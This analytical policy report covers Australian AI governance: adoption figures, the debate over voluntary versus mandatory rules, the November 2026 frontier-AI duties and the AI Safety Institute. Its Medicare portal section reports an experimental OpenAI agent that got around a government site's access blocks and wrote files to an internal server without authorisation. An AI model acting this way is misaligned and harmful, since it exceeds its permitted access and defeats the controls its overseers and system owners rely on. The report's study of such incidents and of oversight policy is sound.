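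Lack of data can also hold back AI development within Australia. SmartCompany notes that large incumbents often hold the best datasets, so a start-up with a good idea for farms or hospitals may have no data to build on. Hickin told the magazine he would "give industry the opportunity", but it is unclear from this which part of industry he meant.

Hickin also touched on dependence in a long interview with The AI Grapple, a business podcast. The topics listed in the show notes include why sovereignty is "about ecosystems, not isolation" and how comfort with an existing supplier can limit progress, but the notes don't give his reasoning. He does not appear to have responded publicly to the October evidence.

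### Adoption, productivity and trust

Estimates of how many Australian businesses use AI range from 12% to about two-thirds. The lowest is the official figure, from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) in *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026). The Centre's own estimate, in *AI adoption insights*, is much higher, as is that of a National Australia Bank (NAB) survey described by Tse (2026) in *NAB report reveals AI adoption highest for SMEs in property and finance*. The highest is in Treasury advice to Chalmers, covered in Information Age's *Treasurer*. The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia (COSBOA) has measured how many firms use AI meaningfully, according to Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren't seeing productivity gains*.

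| Figures from | Sample and date | Use AI at all | Use it deeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Nearly 7,000 businesses, surveyed October 2025 to February 2026 about the 2024–25 financial year | 12% | – |
| The Centre, in *AI adoption insights* | At least 400 small and medium businesses a month, December 2025 to February 2026 | 43% | – |
| NAB, via Tse | About 670 small and medium businesses outside farming, November to December 2025 | 42% | – |
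| Treasury, via Information Age | Advice to the treasurer, around September 2026 | About two-thirds | Under 10% |
| COSBOA, via Dynamic Business | Small businesses, published by September 2026 | – | 14% |

Much of the gap between the ABS and Centre figures probably comes from timing and wording. The ABS asked about the financial year ending in June 2025 and included AI in a list of technologies businesses could tick. The Centre asked owners more recently to describe how far along they were with AI. Very small firms also weigh heavily in the official average. The ABS's *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* puts adoption at 35% for large businesses, 22% for medium ones and about 11% for small and micro businesses. Given the size of its sample, the ABS figure is the better guide to adoption in mid-2025. The Centre's tracking is more useful for changes since then.

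The tracker stood at 41% when Hickin took over, slightly below the 43% in the table. By February 2026, Hickin's first months of talking more about opportunity had not visibly changed the number of firms using AI, although the share of existing users with broad use had reached a seven-month high.

Hickin put agriculture first among Australia's strengths and chose a farmer as his example, but fewer than 30% of agricultural businesses in the Centre's survey were adopting AI, compared with more than half in health and education. The history of zero-till farming, in which growers plant without ploughing, may partly explain the low rate. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio, recounts it in Startup Daily's *Only 7% of Australian businesses broadly use AI. That should worry us* (2026). The method took decades to reach 80 to 90% of Australia's winter cereal regions, and it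 spread because farmers watched other farmers try it and adapted it to their own land. Farmers who are slow to adopt AI may be waiting to see it work on a neighbour's farm, and reassurance about risk would not show them that it works.

The evidence better supports Hickin on how deeply organisations use AI. The AI Grapple's notes describe organisations stuck in an "AI dabble" phase, trying tools without changing how they work. The notes also list as a theme why most AI failures are human and not technical. The data fit the first point well. Leigh puts broad use among small and medium businesses at 7%, close to Treasury's figure for significant use. Kyabram Free Press' *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* cites Reserve Bank data from late 2025 that also showed about one business in ten using AI significantly, and Treasury expects the share to rise.

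Treasury's explanation partly supports the second point. Treasury holds that productivity gains require changes to processes, management and skills, not just new software. This explains disappointing results, but not a model that misleads its users or marks down a group of applicants. A manager who believes that failures are mostly human may look for the fault in the wrong place. According to the notes, an organisation also cannot outsource responsibility to vendors or government. That is true of the decision to use a system, but a small firm still has to take its supplier's word on many things.

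Evidence of productivity gains is thin and mostly self-reported by businesses. In the tracker results released as Hickin arrived, 22% of businesses reported faster decisions and 18% reported better productivity. In *Building AI capability through collaboration*, Hickin (2026) quoted newer NAB research in which one in five small and medium businesses using AI reported transformational improvements, while workforce readiness scored 3.8 out of 10. He took this as a sign that AI benefits businesses and that more of them need help to achieve those benefits. If about 42% of small and medium businesses use AI, as NAB found earlier, then only around 8% of all such businesses would have reported transformational improvements. The result is encouraging for that small group, but it comes from a bank that is now the Centre's partner in training small businesses.

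The effect on the whole economy is harder to find. In September, Bill Browne noted in The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) that AI had so far had little observable effect on employment or output. Official forecasts are also modest. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, expects AI to add about 4.3% to labour productivity over a decade, or roughly 0.4% a year, according to a report quoted in the legal blog barnoldlaw's *Productivity* (2025). That gain would be worth having after two decades of weak growth, but Browne reads the official figures as enough to keep living standards rising at about their usual pace and not much more. AI is improving quickly, so the forecasts may prove too low. For now, they give limited support to the idea that a typical firm takes a bigger risk by not using AI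 than by using it.

Public trust remains low even though use is widespread. Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools like ChatGPT* (2026) found that 58% of people aged 14 and over used an AI tool in an average four weeks of the March quarter. Yet in 2025 almost half of Australians thought the risks outweighed the benefits and two-thirds thought development was moving too fast, according to research by the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body. Munir (2025) reported in *Australia's AI Crisis* that a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG found only New Zealanders less excited and optimistic about AI than Australians.

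Hickin is therefore right that confidence is a problem, and the Centre's survey of non-adopters also suggests this. But none of these surveys tested whether hearing about risks and rules made people distrustful. Many of the people surveyed have used the tools and may be judging from experience. At Microsoft, Hickin treated public worry as a reason to build better assurance, and the figures support that argument at least as well as his newer one about balance. In NAB's *Beyond the Hype* (August 2026), 13% of small and medium businesses wanted a clear checklist of dos and don'ts, while 23% did not want or need AI at all.

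## Should the rules be voluntary or mandatory, and who checks the most powerful models?

Hickin has said very little in public about whether AI rules should be compulsory. His clearest remark came in Malaysia in 2024, while he was still at Microsoft, when he called for both guardrails and flexibility, a position almost anyone in the debate could accept. In March 2025, as he prepared to join the Centre, Information Age asked whether he supported the government's proposal for EU-style AI regulation. He declined to comment and does not appear to have taken a public position since.

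Hickin's silence is weak evidence of his opinion, because a public servant carries out ministers' policy, and ministers have changed direction twice since his appointment. The oversight proposals on his 2024 Microsoft slides were his employer's position, but they are closer to what the government proposed in November 2026 than to the voluntary guidance he now promotes.

### How the policy changed

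In September 2024 the government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The proposal set out ten legal duties, the last of which would have required organisations to certify that they complied. The public had four weeks to respond (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Husic, then the minister, said Australians wanted stronger protections and that "we've heard that, we've listened".

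Two months later, a Senate committee supported a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, with a list of examples that regulators could go beyond, as iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported. A hospital or recruiter could tell fairly clearly from such a list that the law covered it, but firms with unusual uses would still have had to guess whether it covered them.

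In August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended against mandatory guardrails and preferred existing laws that apply to any technology, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The government then dropped its guardrails proposal in the National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, promises protections that are "proportionate, targeted and responsive to emerging AI risks", with new laws where the government finds a need. Ministers were using proportionality to explain how much law the country should have, while Hickin uses it to mean how much care a user should take.

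The government answered the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee's final report. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) compares AI to electricity because both have many purposes. The comparison does not settle much, since governments regulate electricity heavily, with separate rules for power stations, wiring and appliances.

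On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced binding national standards and an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). In the speech he called AI "a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media", according to Matulionyte (2026) in *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*, written for the ADM+S research centre. According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, the office is to design and legislate the standards, including energy and water requirements for large data centres and strong copyright protection for Australian creators. It also has to "unlock" the training of AI models in Australia. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that Albanese expected a bill in early 2027.

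These standards mostly covered the resources AI consumes and who gets paid for them, and did not revive the duties on high-risk uses. Five days later, ministers published a separate list of safety priorities, including a digital duty of care, more privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and a framework for automated decisions by government. IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent.

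Both sides of politics criticised the Office of AI. The Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that it would have no statutory powers, while the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said it would create "more bureaucracy" and hinder adoption, according to the public broadcaster SBS. Shoebridge is right that the office would have no such powers, but its job is to write a law that can give powers to another body.

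### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an experimental AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. This one was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It reached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to the national health scheme, and got around the site's access blocks. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, told the government that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) gives this account.

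The known damage is small. Albanese said the agent had not obtained personal details, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data were aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Descriptions of a hacked Medicare database therefore overstate what the agent is known to have reached. But it is worrying when an agent gets around a government's access controls to answer a research question, whatever it finds, and writing to the server goes further than reading statistics.

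OpenAI said it used the model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products, and had not authorised what the model did. The company told the government by writing to a public mailbox on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident. Services Australia took another five days to alert the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable".

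The government ordered a rapid review. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review was to examine reporting duties, AI companies' obligations, whether existing offences and penalties were adequate, and the defences of government systems.

Parliament was already running an inquiry. It had set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August to examine matters including data sovereignty and whether existing laws were adequate, as Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* explains. The committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it asked the government to:

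- place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents
- give security agencies early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia
- review the protection of government data immediately
- review copyright settings so that creators keep control of their work and receive payment
- set up a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

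OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework. Kwon apologised again and said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. That monitoring matters as much as a reporting rule because a company must notice a breach before it can report it.

The independent senator David Pocock complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had vetted the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reported that the news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser suggested changes and wrote "fine" beside some passages. The co-chairs, Labor's Jo Briskey and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, insisted that the committee worked independently. The markings make the letter weaker evidence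 that Parliament reached its views separately from the government, though they do not prove that the adviser changed the recommendations.

### What the November proposals would require

On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies, meaning the developers of the most technologically advanced models. As set out by So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, they would have to:

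1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models
3. notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
4. allow independent assessment of their models
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks that cover governance, risk management and transparency
6. adapt as standards and rules change with the technology.

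A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose heavy penalties. The government plans to put these measures in the same bill as the data centre and copyright standards. By 10 November it had not published penalty amounts, an estimate of compliance costs or a date for introducing the bill, though it promised further consultation.

The first duty is the most relevant to the Medicare incident because it covers models still in development. A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the agent. The third duty would deal with the delay if the law sets a deadline and specifies where companies must send the report. It is harder to define a frontier company. AI improves so fast that a developer some months behind the leaders may have a model more capable than the best of the previous year. If the law covers only the current leaders, it will leave out systems that would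 recently have counted as the most dangerous in the world.

The rapid review's 18 recommendations are separate from the six duties. They include considering mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. They also include criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Officials are to examine a possible offence of failing to prevent harm for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models' harmful conduct. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but agreeing to consider a measure does not commit it to much. It has gone further than the review recommended on incident reporting.

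The joint committee delivered its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI. It wanted a mechanism to help Australian creators claim payment when companies train models on their work, with penalties for companies that refuse. It asked the government to encourage employers to consult staff before introducing AI tools, after hearing that workers often feel management has imposed AI on them. Dynamic Business also reports that it recommended programs and awareness campaigns to show businesses, especially small ones, how they could benefit from AI.

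The committee kept one of its October requests, which was to give the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency) early access to frontier models. Justin Allen of the security company Huntress welcomed this in Dynamic Business but noted that the recommendations for small firms addressed productivity, not protection from attack. An attacker can get into a larger company's systems through a small supplier that has access to them.

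None of these recommendations is law, and neither the regulator plan nor the committee's report appears to give the National AI Centre a new role. The government wants the regulator to work with the AI Safety Institute. The awareness campaigns resemble what the Centre already does, so it might get more work like that. If Parliament passes the bill, the Centre will still be an adviser, and the regulator's rules will mostly apply to companies outside the Centre's main audience.

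### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute is the government's technical body for advanced AI. Ministers announced it in November 2025, during the National AI Week that the Centre hosts. Its work includes technical assessments, cooperation with other countries on AI safety, and research for industry, academics and the public, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). The institute focuses on what the models can do and how they fail. The Centre tells organisations how to choose and manage the systems they use, and passes on some of the institute's findings.

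*AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, from techpartner.news, reports that unions welcomed the institute as a tool all regulators could use to examine models, many of which come from overseas. Despite the headline, the institute cannot ensure compliance by itself. It can find that a model is dangerous, but requiring a remedy would be up to a regulator, and Australia had no regulator dedicated to frontier models in 2025.

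One advantage of separating testing from enforcement is that companies may discuss faults more openly with testers who cannot fine them. But the regulator will depend on the testers' skill, and the institute is new. Ministers planned for it to start work in early 2026, but as of late July its general manager had only recently been appointed. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) reported that the institute's first publication, on the risks that arise when AI agents from different organisations interact, was a study the industry department commissioned from Gradient Institute. Commissioning outside experts is a sensible way to begin, but independent evaluation of frontier models requires people who can test them closely and continually. The rapid review asked the institute to work out what capacity it needs for this.

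Australia also has to persuade companies to cooperate. It can threaten to keep a company out of its market, but most frontier models come from abroad and the market is fairly small. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and she wanted to attract the computing used for training. That would give the government something companies want. She named existing copyright licensing arrangements as the main barrier. The government has promised creators strong protection, but creators may object most to the terms most likely to bring training to Australia.

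### The case for and against compulsion

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it covers harm regardless of the tool that caused it. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether a manager or a computer program rejected the applicant. A separate AI law could duplicate existing duties, define the technology badly and go out of date. The Productivity Commission also worried that mandatory guardrails would discourage innovation, and the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, lobbied against rules that might limit productivity gains.

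Small firms have another reason for concern, since compliance costs a business of 30 people far more per employee than it costs a bank. This concern applies less to the 2024 proposal, which covered high-risk uses and would have left most everyday office tools alone. It barely applies to the November duties, which fall on a few very large developers.

Existing law can be hard to enforce in practice. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked the applications, and bias in the ranking is hard to prove without records or test results. The mandatory guardrails would have required firms to keep such evidence, whereas voluntary guidance only recommends it. Fifth Quadrant also found that few organisations had a way for people harmed by an AI system to seek a remedy. That finding is the best evidence for mandatory rules, because providing this protection costs the organisation money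 and mostly benefits other people.

Public distrust is another argument for binding rules. Albanese argued in November that "social licence slipped" in countries without guardrails or standards. According to the July list of priorities published by the Attorney-General's Department, Australians must have confidence in the safety of AI before the country can gain its full benefits. Hickin used much the same reasoning at Microsoft, where it led to internal company checks, but ministers have used it to justify law. A company's own checks may be excellent, but a suspicious public has more reason to believe an outsider who can inspect the company and impose a penalty. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) noted that global unease had also grown after hacking incidents involving several AI companies.

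Businesses can fairly complain about the government's changes in policy. It proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024, dropped them 15 months later and promised different binding standards seven months after that. Research from the University of Technology Sydney and e61 suggests that this kind of unpredictability discourages investment. A modest, lasting law might burden firms less than years of uncertainty about which proposal will survive.

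White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Marles presented the November plan as a way to strengthen security while allowing innovation to expand. The case for mandatory rules is strong for frontier developers because they are few and rich, their mistakes can harm people who never chose to use their products, and at least one says it supports mandatory reporting. Whether rules are mandatory for deployers should depend on the use, and the case for binding rules is much stronger for hiring, credit and medical decisions than for meeting transcripts.

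### What voluntary guidance for deployers can reduce

Voluntary guidance for deployers could not have prevented the Medicare incident, because no Australian organisation had deployed the agent. Services Australia could have followed all six practices for its own AI systems and still been exposed to someone else's. Better ordinary security might have helped, so the rapid review recommended stronger baseline defences and fewer government systems reachable from the internet.

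The Centre's guidance also includes advice for developers on safety testing, but an overseas company can ignore that advice without consequence, and the guidance gives the government no way to find out whether a company has done so.

A company can control only some of the risks that arise when its AI agents deal with those of other organisations. It can limit what its own agents may buy, sign or disclose, and ensure that someone can stop them. It cannot inspect a supplier's agents in the same way, so common rules would help even a careful company.

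Deployers have the most influence over ordinary harms, such as a biased shortlist, a leaked client file or a customer who cannot reach a person. The Centre's advice can do real good here if organisations follow it. But the government dropped its mandatory guardrails for these harms, and the November duties do not replace them. Binding rules are coming for the companies that the Centre could never have compelled, but an employer that ranks job applicants badly will still answer mainly to existing law and whatever results from the July priorities.
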